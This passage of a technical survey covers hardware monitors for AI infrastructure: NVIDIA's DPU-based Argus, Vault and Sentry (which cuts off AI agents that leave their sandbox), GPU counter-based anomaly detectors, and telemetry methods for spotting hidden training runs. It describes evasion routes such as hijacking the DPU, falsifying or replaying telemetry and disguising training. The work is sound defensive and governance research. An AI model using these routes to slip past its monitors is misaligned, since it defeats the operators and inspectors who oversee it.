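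Vault has to allow the serving program to read the weights, so an intruder who controlled that program would have the same permission. Vault also relies on Argus to identify the process correctly. If Argus misidentifies it, Vault may give an intruder the file or block a legitimate program from reading it, which could stop a service. Once the weights are in GPU memory, Vault no longer controls access to them.

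NVIDIA says its DPUs can enforce file and network policies at up to 800 gigabits per second, the maximum network speed of a BlueField-4. It is in effect claiming that the checks don't slow the card down, but it has not described a test of this. In its account of the launch, in mid-2026, WWT still called Vault a proof of concept and advised customers to try it outside production.

### Sentry and the OpenShell Reference Architecture

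In October 2026, NVIDIA announced the OpenShell Reference Architecture, a design for running AI agents that applies the same idea. OpenShell itself is open-source software that runs on the host. NVIDIA (2026) divides it into four parts: a gateway that manages policies, a sandbox that isolates the agent, a supervisor that checks the agent's outgoing requests, and a tool that checks whether a policy grants more than the organisation allows.

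OpenShell's restrictions could fail if an agent broke out of the sandbox and gained control of the host. Sentry, which runs on a BlueField-4 DPU, provides a second layer. According to NVIDIA (2026), the DPU is on the server's only path to the model. Part of Sentry decrypts the agent's messages and checks them against written rules, using AI models to help classify the messages. Argus adds information from the host's memory, such as whether the agent's container has changed.

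Sentry can stop an agent from making new plans by blocking its connection to the model, which the agent needs to decide what to do next. A program the agent has already started could keep running on the host, so the operator still has to shut it down or cut off its network access.

NVIDIA said in its announcement that Sentry isolates and stops an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its software boundary, and that Sentry increases the number of agents a system can run by up to 20 per cent. Gibson (2026), in *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents*, repeats both claims as facts, while Pogorelec (2026), in *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries*, attributes them to NVIDIA. Nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of either claim.

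CoreWeave, a cloud company, tested part of the design and found that agents' sandboxes started more than three times as fast on NVIDIA's Vera CPU as on a leading x86 processor. This result applies to the CPU, not to Sentry.

A response within milliseconds is plausible when the forbidden action is sending a message through the DPU, because Sentry can block the message. Detection could take longer if the only evidence is in host memory, because Argus would not find it until its next scan. The capacity figure presumably reflects security work moved from the host's CPU to the DPU. If so, the gain would depend on how much work the host's security software was doing before.

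By December 2026, NVIDIA listed CrowdStrike, IBM and Palantir among the companies that had adopted OpenShell. Their adoption suggests that the design meets a need, but it is not evidence that Sentry detects misbehaviour reliably. Sentry may treat a harmful request as normal if it breaks no written rule, and so may the people who wrote the rules.

### Other places for a monitor

A monitor inside the accelerator would have the best access to the calculations, but only the manufacturer can put one there. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in monitors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace those without them in leading AI development. They suggest faster alternatives, such as replacing the network card, reprogramming the BMC, or adding a device to a spare slot.

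| Place | What it can observe | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPU | Host memory and the traffic that crosses the DPU | Many AI servers already have one | Complex software; connected to the host |
| BMC | Temperature, power, firmware and restarts | Works even when the server is off | Slow; little information about running software |
| Dedicated security chip | Mainly firmware and the identity of components | Small enough to examine thoroughly | Little information about running software |
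| Device in a spare slot | Possibly host and GPU memory | Can come from another supplier | Host settings may block it; someone could remove it |
| Inside the accelerator | The calculations themselves | Best access | Takes years; only the manufacturer can add it |
| Outside the server | Power draw and network traffic | Shares no parts with the server | Imprecise evidence |

A monitor further from the calculations is generally harder for an intruder to reach, but it also gets less informative evidence. A processor outside the server would be poor at catching the shell, which uses very little power, though it might detect the connection to an unfamiliar computer. It would be better at detecting a miner that keeps the GPUs busy all night. The BMC can detect unexpected firmware changes or restarts, but the critical flaw in the DGX A100's BMC shows that it needs monitoring too.

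### Is the monitor really out of reach?

The DPU is a separate computer, but it is connected to the host and may accept instructions from it. NVIDIA's release notes for DOCA list a host driver, RShim, that lets an administrator load the DPU's start-up software, debug the DPU or log in to it. An intruder with the same rights on the host might also be able to use RShim.

Operators can limit the host's access to the DPU. BlueField-2 had a restricted mode for this, according to *A Comprehensive Study on Optimizing Systems with Data Processing Units* (2023). But the Argus manual doesn't list a restricted mode among its requirements, so someone could install Argus as instructed and still leave the DPU open to the host.

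BlueField DPUs have also had serious flaws:

- In 2024, TZCERT, Tanzania's computer emergency team, warned of a flaw in the BMCs of BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 that could let an attacker take control.
- INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23256* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw that let someone with local access change a BlueField's configuration. It scored 8.7 out of 10 for severity. heise's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* reported that patches were available and that there were no known attacks.
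- In October 2025, the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) listed a flaw that could let a highly privileged user run code on a BlueField.
- INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) describes a flaw that could let a user of a "virtual function" run code on the card. It scored 9.0.
- Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* covers another flaw from July 2026, also with a score of 9.0, in the BlueField-3's software for virtual network cards.

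The virtual-function flaw is the most worrying for a cloud operator. A virtual function is a share of a network card that appears to a virtual machine as a separate card. Cloud operators commonly assign virtual functions to tenants, so a tenant might have been able to attack the monitor from inside the monitored machine.

A separate monitor can still help despite these flaws. Host operating systems have serious flaws too, and an intruder who has broken into the host would need a second flaw, or a badly configured DPU, to reach the monitor. But a DPU that nobody patches may add little protection.

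A hijacked monitor could also do more harm than a hijacked program on the host. Argus needs privileged access to read memory across the whole system, and NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service* says that Argus scans all the host's systems by default. Sentry decrypts agents' conversations with the model. An NVIDIA executive quoted in *AI networking adds security* (Albertson, 2026) describes BlueField-4 as collecting telemetry "from everything, from memory, from storage". Argus's software limits it to operating-system records, but an intruder on the DPU could ignore that limit.

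Installing Argus can weaken another defence. If the IOMMU blocks the DPU's reads, NVIDIA instructs administrators to switch it to "passthrough" mode, in which the host's devices can generally reach host memory without the usual limits. The setting in the manual also applies to the host's other devices, including its GPUs, so it might reopen the route into host memory that GDDRHammer and GeForge used. An operator should relax the limits for only the DPU where the system allows it.

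Passthrough is configured on the host, so the operator of a rented bare-metal server may need the tenant's cooperation to monitor the tenant.

### Making the monitor easier to trust

The same company, such as NVIDIA, often makes both the DPU and the GPUs. This hardly matters to a company worried about criminals, since it already has to trust NVIDIA's chips. It matters more to a government that suspects the manufacturer, or to anyone worried that stolen NVIDIA signing keys could be used against both the GPUs and the DPU.

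NVIDIA says Sentry's telemetry is attested and its records are tamper-evident. Attestation would reveal that the monitor had been altered, but not that an intruder had exploited flaws in the approved version.

Reducing the amount of code would remove some of those flaws. BlueField-4 instead adds code by combining memory inspection, file control, message decryption and AI classifiers on one card. Petrie and Aarne propose a separate processor with open-source designs that outsiders can audit. Interpreting all of Linux's records would be hard for a small processor, but it could calculate a checksum of a model's weights and compare it with that of the original weights. This check would detect the tampering that Argus misses, if the processor could reliably read GPU memory.

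A second supplier could help if the concern is NVIDIA itself. Kerravala lists Palo Alto, Check Point and Fortinet among the companies whose products can run on NVIDIA's security platforms. Trend Micro already sells detection software that runs on BlueField and takes its data from Argus. This software might catch an attack that NVIDIA's rules miss, but false data that misled Argus would mislead it too, and an intruder who controlled the DPU could disable both.

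Separate hardware would provide more independence. AMD and Intel also make DPUs (*Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs*, 2026), although NVIDIA's latest racks come with BlueField built in. Petrie and Aarne note that an NVL72 tray has eight drive slots, some of which may be free for a monitoring device.

A second monitor with access to host memory gives intruders another target, but it can have fewer privileges than the first. A DPU has to write to host memory to deliver incoming network data. A device that only monitors doesn't, so the IOMMU can give it read-only access. An intruder who hijacked it could still steal secrets from the host's memory, but could not use it to change a running program.

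## Detecting abnormal execution from performance counters

The accelerator's own performance counters can provide evidence that Argus misses, because they record the activity of the GPU kernels themselves.

A GPU kernel usually does much the same work each time it runs. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices by the standard method takes about 69 billion multiplications, whatever numbers the matrices contain. If an operator records the counters during a trusted run, later runs with the same input size should produce a similar pattern. The pattern should change if an intruder redirects the kernel to other code or makes a model skip a layer.

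Counters are a poor way to detect altered weights, however, because a model does the same amount of work whatever its weights are.

### Why one profile of a whole program fails

The simplest reference profile is a single recording of the whole program. Researchers have mostly tried this on simple CPUs and small embedded devices, running programs that do the same thing every time. Almusaddar and colleagues, who built ShadowScope, explain why it works badly on a GPU:

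- Thousands of threads run at once, and the counters mix their activity together.
- The GPU decides while it is running which threads go next, so the same work can finish sooner or later.
- Other programs on the GPU compete for memory and add their own activity to some of the counts.
- The amount of work depends on the input. A longer question to a chatbot means larger matrices.

Small delays cause much of the difficulty in comparing a running program with its profile. If the first GPU kernel finishes five milliseconds late, everything after it runs five milliseconds behind the profile. A monitor that compared the run with the profile moment by moment would report a long series of mismatches in a healthy program.

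### How ShadowScope checks a run

ShadowScope compares the program one piece at a time, so a delay in one piece doesn't spoil the comparison of the next.

1. **Split the program.** Each segment is usually one GPU kernel, but it can also be a data transfer or a phase within a GPU kernel.
2. **Mark the boundaries.** The program launches a tiny extra GPU kernel before and after each segment. This marker performs an unusual memory operation that ordinary GPU kernels seldom use, so a spike in that operation's counter shows where a segment starts and ends.
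3. **Record the counters.** A thread on the host CPU repeatedly reads four of them. In one set of tests they counted instructions, memory reads, memory writes and the marker's operation.
4. **Choose the profile.** The marker can also signal the size of the input and the number of threads, so the monitor can select a profile recorded under the same conditions.
5. **Compare the two.** The monitor slides one recording along the other to find the best alignment, then calculates how similar they are.
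6. **Decide.** A similarity above 0.8 counts as a match. Four mismatches in a row raise an alarm.

The similarity score is a correlation coefficient. If *x* is the series of readings in the profile and *y* the series from the live run, and a bar marks an average, then

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \; \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the two series rise and fall together exactly, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. Here is an invented example with six readings of one counter, already lined up:

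| Recording | Readings | Similarity to profile |
|---|---|---|
| Reference profile | 2, 4, 9, 9, 4, 2 | – |
| Ordinary run | 2, 5, 8, 9, 4, 2 | 0.98 |
| Altered run | 2, 4, 9, 2, 9, 4 | 0.25 |

All three recordings add up to 30, so a monitor that checked only the total would have missed the altered run.

Waiting for four mismatches in a row reduces false alarms but slows the response. If one comparison in ten failed by chance, independently of the others, four in a row would fail once in 10,000 tries. The true rate would be higher, because whatever disturbs one reading often disturbs the next.

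### How well it worked

Almusaddar and colleagues tested four attacks on two NVIDIA GPUs, the data-centre V100 and the consumer RTX 4060. For each program, they made 100 recordings to build the profile, 100 of normal runs and 100 during an attack.

| Attack | GPU | Programs | Average detection rate | Average false-positive rate | Worst false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow: malicious input diverts a GPU kernel to the attacker's code | V100 | 7 | 96% | 9% | 25% |
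| "Mind control": the attacker disables layers of a neural network | V100 | 4 | 95% | 2% | 4% |
| Rowhammer | RTX 4060 | 7 | 100% | 4% | 12% |
| Slowdown: the attacker blocks memory that other programs need | RTX 4060 | 7 | 100% | 4% | 12% |

In the Rowhammer test, ShadowScope detected the unusual memory traffic without relying on bit flips. This is an advantage over error counters, which can respond only after a bit flips.

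Some programs had no false alarms, but 100 normal runs are too few to prove that the rate is close to zero. A monitor that wrongly flagged 3 per cent of normal runs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of 100.

ShadowScope performed worst on short GPU kernels. On a sorting program, it missed 13 per cent of buffer overflows and flagged a quarter of normal runs. NVIDIA's profiling library, CUPTI, reads the counters too slowly to capture such brief activity, and collected fewer than 20 readings for some kernels. Accuracy also fell in the memory tests when there were fewer than 50 readings. This is a serious problem for chatbots, because a language model can run many kernels in the few milliseconds it takes to produce a token.

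In the detection tests, each program ran without other legitimate programs beside it. In a separate test, Almusaddar and colleagues ran AlexNet, an image-recognition model, beside other work and compared the recordings using a different measure of similarity. The score fell from 0.98 when AlexNet ran alone to 0.95 beside other copies of AlexNet and 0.90 beside a program that adds lists of numbers. They describe ShadowScope as robust to noise but acknowledge that the lower score might increase false alarms, an effect they didn't measure.

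CUPTI can only profile GPU kernels in the same program context as the profiler, so whoever runs the program has to build the monitor into it. A cloud operator couldn't attach it to a tenant's job from outside.

### Moving the check onto the chip

Almusaddar and colleagues propose a hardware version, ShadowScope+, that would sample faster and monitor without the host CPU. Each of the GPU's multiprocessors would have its own set of counters. A new circuit on the chip would add up their readings, compare the totals with the profile and stop the GPU kernel if they differed too much.

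The extra circuits would increase the chip's area by an estimated 0.03 per cent. Programs would run 4.6 per cent slower on average, with slowdowns ranging from 0.4 per cent for a sorting program to 9.2 per cent for CifarNet, a small image-recognition model. Neural networks tend to slow down more because the monitor's data competes with theirs for connections inside the chip, so the average may understate the slowdown in an AI data centre.

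No one has built this version. The figures come from GPGPU-Sim, a GPU simulator, set up to imitate NVIDIA's GTX 480 from 2010. That card had 15 multiprocessors, while NVIDIA's Rubin has 224, so a circuit collecting readings from all of them would handle much more traffic.

The security tests were also limited. The simulated monitor detected when an attacker removed a layer from AlexNet, because it received nine segments instead of ten. In four other programs, diverted GPU kernels had similarity scores below 0.09 against normal ones. These low scores are encouraging, but the evaluation does not include a false-positive rate, and the false-positive rate was the main weakness of the software version.

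### Counters for AI operations

Ordinary performance counters measure how much work a chip does. SAMURAI, a University of Florida design, adds counters for the numbers that a neural network produces. Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia (2025), in *Runtime Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Accelerators Using Performance Counters*, use it to catch adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. For example, a model can label an altered photograph of a cat as a dog even though the photograph looks unchanged to a person.

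When an accelerator processes a deceptively altered image, it is still working correctly, unlike a GPU running a hijacked kernel, and the amount of arithmetic should be the same as usual. SAMURAI therefore also records features of each layer's output, such as the share of zeros and the average, highest value, lowest value and spread. A small on-chip classifier called TANTO learns which combinations of these features suggest an altered image.

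The researchers made their adversarial images with DeepFool, a published method that looks for the smallest change needed to fool a model. They tested three image-recognition models, VGG16, ResNet18 and AlexNet, on three standard sets of small pictures, and compared six kinds of classifier for TANTO. Accuracy ranged from 90 to 98 per cent across these combinations, and the paper's headline figure is "up to 97%".

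Accuracy combines missed alterations and false alarms, which matter differently to an operator. If half the test images are altered, 97 per cent accuracy could mean that TANTO misses 6 per cent of the altered images and flags no clean ones, or that it catches every altered image and flags 6 per cent of the clean ones. Rahaman and colleagues report only the overall accuracy.

They report that monitoring adds between 3.9 and 20.7 per cent to the time needed for each image, but they calculated those percentages from the total time with monitoring included. Most engineers would calculate the overhead from the time without monitoring, which gives a range of 4 to 26 per cent. With the ResNet-101 model, for example, the time rose from 1.4 to 1.765 seconds, an increase of 26 per cent.

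The overhead on a real chip is uncertain because the new counters have only been proposed. In the experiment, software attached to the model collected the values the counters would have recorded. Each combination of model and images produced between 107 and 517 megabytes of recordings, so a working version would need to summarise a lot of data quickly. Rahaman and colleagues leave efficient counters and generative AI models to future work.

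SAMURAI's approach might help detect altered weights, since different weights produce different outputs even when the amount of work stays the same. Nobody appears to have tested this. An edit that changes a model's answers on only one subject might leave the averages almost unchanged.

### Six workloads on an L40S

Both of those designs need detailed counters. Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026), in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, tried a cruder approach with telemetry that ordinary users can already read. They collected 20 readings from an NVIDIA L40S GPU ten times a second, including temperature, power, utilisation, clock speeds, PCIe traffic and memory errors. They recorded six workloads for five minutes each:

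| Workload | Average power | Reported utilisation | Typical clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 45 W | 0% | Varies up to 1,755 MHz |
| Imitation training | 349 W | 99.7% | 1,478 MHz |
| Imitation inference | Under 90 W | 0% | 2,520 MHz |
| Imitation mining | 87 W | 0% | 2,422 MHz |
| Copying data out of the GPU | 34 W | 0% | 210 MHz |
| Rowhammer | 237 W | 100% | 2,520 MHz |

The six workloads differ clearly in their average measurements over the recording. For example, training and Rowhammer both kept the GPU fully busy, but Rowhammer used about a third less power because the GPU spent much of its time waiting for memory.

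The memory-error counters stayed at zero, even during the Rowhammer workload. The most likely explanation is that no bits flipped, since GPUThor caused no flips on the closely related L40. The counters would also have stayed at zero if ECC had been off. An operator relying on error counts alone would have missed the attempt, but the power and utilisation readings showed unusual activity.

It is less clear whether those readings would identify Rowhammer in a working data centre. Generating text with a large language model is also limited mainly by memory speed, so it too can keep a GPU fully busy below its maximum power. The inference workload tested here was a two-layer network that paused for 40 milliseconds between batches, so it poorly represents a busy chatbot.

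Two of the other recordings are hard to believe. The GPU was supposed to be copying a gigabyte of data to the host repeatedly, but the telemetry showed it sending about 603 kilobytes a second. At that speed, one copy would take 28 minutes, and the recording lasted only five minutes. Either the GPU did not make the copies as planned or the PCIe reading missed most of the traffic.

The mining result is also odd. Real miners try to keep a GPU busy, and this workload supposedly used the same multiplication as the training workload, yet it drew a quarter of the power and the counter showed no utilisation. Benda and colleagues see this as a sign of code that avoids the utilisation counter, but the GPU may also have had a program open and no work to do. Until someone repeats the test with real mining software, these readings are a weak basis for an alarm.

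The study shows that the averages differ, but it doesn't test a detector, so it reports no detection or false-positive rate. The "stacked hardware security controller" in the title, a separate chip bonded to the accelerator, is only a proposal. Ordinary software collected the readings through NVIDIA's standard interface, so an intruder who controlled the host could have falsified them.

### What happened on CPUs

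Researchers had similar hopes for CPU counters more than a decade ago. In *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection*, Demme, Maycock and colleagues (2013) trained classifiers on counter readings from known malicious programs. The classifiers could recognise many variants of those programs, and dozens of security papers followed.

Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018) argued in *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?* that using these counters to detect malware was unsound, mainly because low-level counts don't reveal intent. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key, while a user may encrypt the same files for privacy. The CPU does the same work whether the attacker or the user holds the key.

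Zhou and colleagues also objected to how earlier researchers had tested their detectors. Several had recorded each program many times and split the recordings between the training and test data, so the classifier was tested on programs it had been trained on. Zhou's team ran 962 malicious and 962 harmless programs on Windows and divided the data both this way and with each program in only one set. They used the F1-score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

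In one trial, keeping the test programs out of the training data lowered the best classifier's score from 85 to 81 per cent, and a neural network's from 79 to 36. But over 1,000 repeated rounds of testing, average scores were nearly the same whether or not the training data included the test programs, so the neural network's large drop was mostly due to an unlucky split of the data. More importantly, even the best classifiers scored only about 80 to 85 per cent with either method.

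Zhou and colleagues calculated that a detector would wrongly flag 264 of the 1,323 program files in a standard copy of Windows 7. They took 20 per cent of the files because about 20 per cent of alarms were false, but they should have used the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless programs that are flagged. Their best classifier's results on unfamiliar programs imply a rate of about 15 per cent, or roughly 190 files, which would still make the detector useless.

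The last test used Notepad++, a popular text editor, with ransomware added. Five of the six classifiers missed the ransomware, and the sixth did little better than chance, because the editor's normal activity masked the encryption.

Das, Werner and colleagues (2019), in *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security*, found that counts varied between identical runs and that some were wrong. A program that repeated one memory operation a million times registered as 253 instructions. Of the 41 security papers they reviewed, only four acknowledged that counts vary.

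Other programs also caused errors, because a CPU core constantly switches between programs and its counters keep counting unless something saves and restores them at each switch. One malicious program in the study was switched 11,735 times in a minute, which may have spoiled about 15 per cent of its data. On a busy machine, saving the counts properly raised the average score for classifying malware by family from about 75 to 82 per cent. Das and colleagues concluded that counters were still "too fragile to be used as the sole source of features" for detecting malware.

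In *A Cautionary Tale* (2021), Zhou, Gupta and colleagues reported that many researchers had since avoided the mistakes they identified. Later work suggests that better methods haven't solved the underlying problem. In *Can We Really Detect Cache Side-Channel Attacks by Monitoring Performance Counters?* (2024), Zhu, Yarom and colleagues examined detectors for programs that spy on others through shared parts of a CPU, and found that most of the promising results were unlikely to carry over to realistic use. In *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2026), Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues got 82 per cent accuracy from a neural network with 16 counters and 77 per cent with two. Using fewer counters is more realistic, because many CPUs can record only four to six chosen events at a time.

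### Which objections the GPU studies answer

ShadowScope deals well with the objection about intent because it only checks whether a familiar GPU kernel is behaving as it did before. It can detect a change without identifying the cause, whereas the CPU detectors had to determine whether an unfamiliar program was malicious. ShadowScope's profiles are built from normal runs alone, so it doesn't need examples of earlier attacks.

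Because ShadowScope relies on recorded profiles, it suits some AI workloads better than others. A service that runs one model for months uses a limited set of GPU kernels, which the operator can profile in advance. A research cluster runs new code every day, most of which would have no profile. Even a stable service would need profiles for many input sizes, and probably new ones after a software update or a GPU change. ShadowScope's tests used programs that already had profiles, so they don't show how often legitimate changes would cause alarms.

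SAMURAI and the L40S study are closer to the older CPU work. TANTO was trained on DeepFool images and tested on more DeepFool images, so its accuracy against other attacks is unknown. Benda and colleagues held out no test data and compared averages from the same recordings they used to describe each workload.

The GPU studies have not solved interference from other programs. With interference, ShadowScope's recordings became less similar to the profile, and the effect on its alarms is unknown. Benda and colleagues avoided the problem by reserving the whole GPU, after earlier recordings of a supposedly idle GPU showed 99 per cent utilisation from other users' jobs. Many large AI services also give each GPU to a single job, so interference matters less to them than to cloud operators who divide a GPU between tenants.

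An attacker who knows what a monitor measures may be able to make harmful work resemble normal work, and none of the three GPU studies tested its method against someone trying to do so.

Putting the detector on the chip would protect it from an intruder on the host, but the detector could still fail. *Silent Blindness* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues, 2026) simulated single faults in the circuits of CPU malware detectors, such as a stored bit that flips or a comparison that always gives the same result. In one detector with four counters, the worst fault cut the share of malware caught from 97 to 37 per cent. About half of that detector's possible faults barely changed its detection or false-positive rates, so an operator would be unlikely to notice them. ShadowScope+ and TANTO would need similar circuits. Operators could check for the more serious faults by regularly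 running a harmless program that should set off the alarm.

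## Identifying a chip's workload from its power draw and activity readings

ShadowScope can check only programs that the operator has already recorded. Often only the machine's user knows which program is running, so a monitor has to work out from the chip's behaviour whether the chip is training a model, running one or doing something unrelated to AI.

A cloud operator could use workload identification to find stolen computing, such as covert cryptocurrency mining, or a tenant running work its contract doesn't allow. An outside inspector could use it to check whether a company or country was keeping to an agreement on AI training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, give the example of a US order, issued in October 2023 and repealed in January 2025, that required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Some proposed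 international agreements would go further by restricting large training runs while allowing inference. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical methods for checking such agreements were not yet feasible, but argued that physical inspections could often replace them.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) divides an inspector's job into two parts. Completeness means accounting for every chip that could train a model, and correctness means checking that the known chips do only the work their owner declared. Identifying workloads helps with correctness but can't reveal a chip that nobody is measuring.

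### How training differs from inference

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and predicts each next token. In the backward pass, the GPU works back through the model's layers, calculating how each weight should change to reduce the errors. The weight update then makes those changes. Inference needs only forward passes.

For each token, a forward pass takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about four, because the GPU has to work out how the errors depend on each layer's inputs as well as on its weights. Training a model with *N* weights therefore takes about

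$$2N + 4N = 6N$$

operations per token, against 2*N* for inference. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is 48 billion operations instead of 16 billion.

The weight update adds little arithmetic, but the GPU must read and rewrite the weights it is training, along with other values the training software stores for each one. Memory speed limits this phase, so the arithmetic units are idle for much of it and draw less current.

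Language model inference also has two parts. The model first processes the prompt many tokens at once, then generates the reply one token at a time.

| Phase | Part of | What mainly limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass over a batch of text | Training | Arithmetic |
| Backward pass | Training | Arithmetic |
| Weight update | Training | Memory |
| Reading a prompt | Inference | Arithmetic |
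| Generating a reply | Inference | Memory |

Processing prompts involves almost the same computation as the forward pass in training. A chip that summarises long documents all day is therefore harder to distinguish from a training chip than one that generates long replies.

Total energy use alone can't reliably distinguish training from inference, although it would be the simplest test. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token, but a power meter doesn't count tokens, so an inference service that reads three times as many tokens could use about as much energy as a training run. The energy used per operation also varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found a 25-fold range for matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA A100. An operation used 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) when the GPU multiplied zeros in an 8-bit format,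 and 19.5 picojoules when it multiplied 32-bit values chosen to switch as many transistors as possible.

From these measurements, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much extra work an inspector could miss by checking only total energy, even after confirming that the declared work had run. The upper limit was 1.16 times the chip's full capacity, which is possible because a chip can do more operations per second in a simpler number format than in the declared one. In a schedule the researchers constructed, the extra work came to 0.41 of capacity. With further checks, such as rerunning the declared work, the upper limit fell to as little as 0.059. Total energy is therefore weak evidence alone but could be useful to an inspector who can repeat the owner's calculations.

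A chip's ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic isn't enough to show that it is training a model. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 101 of them had a ratio in the range typical of training. Changes in the chip's activity over time are better evidence, because training repeats the same three phases for hours.

### Nine readings, once a second

NVIDIA's GPUs report basic telemetry through a standard interface called NVML. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of its readings once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, the speeds of the processor and memory clocks, and the data sent and received over PCIe.

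The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200, a data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as mining, video processing and scientific simulation. Software divided the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each window, such as the average power, how regularly it rose and fell, and how quickly the memory filled up.

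A random forest, a classifier made up of 400 decision trees, then labelled each window. Each tree applies a series of simple tests to the features and votes on whether the window shows training. The forest labelled 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. It detected 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work as training. About 62 per cent of the runs were training, so labelling every window as training would have been correct roughly that often. Five-second windows worked almost as well as 30-second ones.

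The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When the researchers trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was right at least 99.4 per cent of the time on undisguised work. The eight training GPUs had probably run many of the same programs as the ninth, so this was a better test of new chips than of new workloads. A classifier trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre GPUs, so an operator would need training examples from a range of hardware.

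An operator can rearrange a training run so that it looks less like training, but this usually slows the run or makes the model learn less. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 kinds of disguise, each on a classifier trained on other kinds but not that one. On average, the classifier detected 92.2 per cent of the disguised training, but it detected less than 90 per cent for five kinds and only 43 per cent for the hardest. Once trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. On servers with up to eight GPUs, it detected at least 99.6 per cent of training spread over several chips, even when it had not been trained on the disguise.

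Rahman works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement that would need this kind of check. But the study reports its worst result along with its best, and the researchers released the programs they tested so that others can look for weaknesses.

Collecting these readings doesn't measurably slow the GPU, but detailed profiling slows it greatly. Rahman and Tajdari compare their method with WAVE, a system that reads 24 performance counters for each GPU kernel to identify which family of model a chip is running. WAVE relies on a debugging tool that adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time, so a one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes. No commercial service could tolerate that slowdown continuously, although an inspector might use such a tool for an occasional spot check.

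The nine readings don't include a model's weights, its training data or users' questions. A tenant may therefore accept a monitor that collects them more readily than one that reads memory, though thieves can also learn from power readings.

### When the owner controls the readings

A cloud operator that rents out virtual machines can collect power and activity readings itself, but a bare-metal tenant could interfere with them. The problem is greater for an inspector, because the machine's owner controls all its software.

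A power reading passes from a sensor on the GPU through the GPU's firmware, the driver and a program on the host before it reaches the monitor. Someone who controls that path could send made-up readings or replay earlier ones from a permitted job. A better classifier would not help, because its input would be false.

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that an inspector would need:

- a way to read the sensors that the owner can't alter;
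- a signature on each reading from a key in the chip, with a nonce to prevent replays;
- attestation that the monitoring software and its classifier are the approved versions.

The attestation methods in current GPUs provide parts of this, but Kimpson and colleagues write that the protected sensor path and attested monitoring firmware do not yet exist.

An outside meter could at least catch a crude falsehood. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 into a household smart plug and compared its readings with the GPU's own. For ordinary workloads, the relationship was roughly

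$$\text{power at the wall} = 0.97 \times \text{power reported by the GPU} + 76 \text{ watts}$$

If a GPU were drawing 350 watts but its owner reported 100, the power measured at the plug would be about 416 watts, rather than the 173 or so expected from the report. Individual readings typically differed from the formula's predictions by 38 watts, so this check would miss small misreports. Readings from a server with eight GPUs and many fans would probably vary more.

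Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assume that an inspector can trust neither the host nor the GPU. They ignore what the chip reports about itself and give it timed tasks, because a busy chip takes longer to answer. There are four kinds:

- **Hash puzzles.** The GPU tries many inputs until it finds one whose hash is below a target. This tests its capacity for parallel work and takes an unpredictable number of attempts.
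- **Sequential puzzles.** Each step needs the result of the one before, so adding processors doesn't speed up a single puzzle. The timing is much steadier.
- **Matrix multiplication.** This uses the GPU's tensor cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI.
- **Memory checks.** The GPU keeps a large block of random data in its own memory and, at unpredictable times, has to calculate a hash from it.

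The memory check gave the clearest result. On an H100 with a 60 GB block, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory instead of the GPU's. When a language model with 72 billion weights ran on the same GPU, the model and the block didn't both fit in its memory, so part of the block spilled into host memory and the answers slowed down.

The method's main drawback is that it takes resources from legitimate work. The block filled three-quarters of the memory on an 80 GB GPU, so the check is best suited to chips that the owner has declared idle or lightly used. The other three tasks need less memory, but running them continuously uses extra power and competes with the customer's work.

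A late response shows that a chip is busy but not whether it is training. The tasks can identify the GPU model that responded but not the individual chip. Monfared and colleagues report clear timing differences, but they did not set thresholds or measure detection and false-positive rates.

### A current probe outside the chip

A sensor that belongs to the inspector avoids the owner's software altogether. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes separate sensors for this reason.

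In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that senses changes in current, around the auxiliary power cable of an NVIDIA H200 GPU. They took about 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

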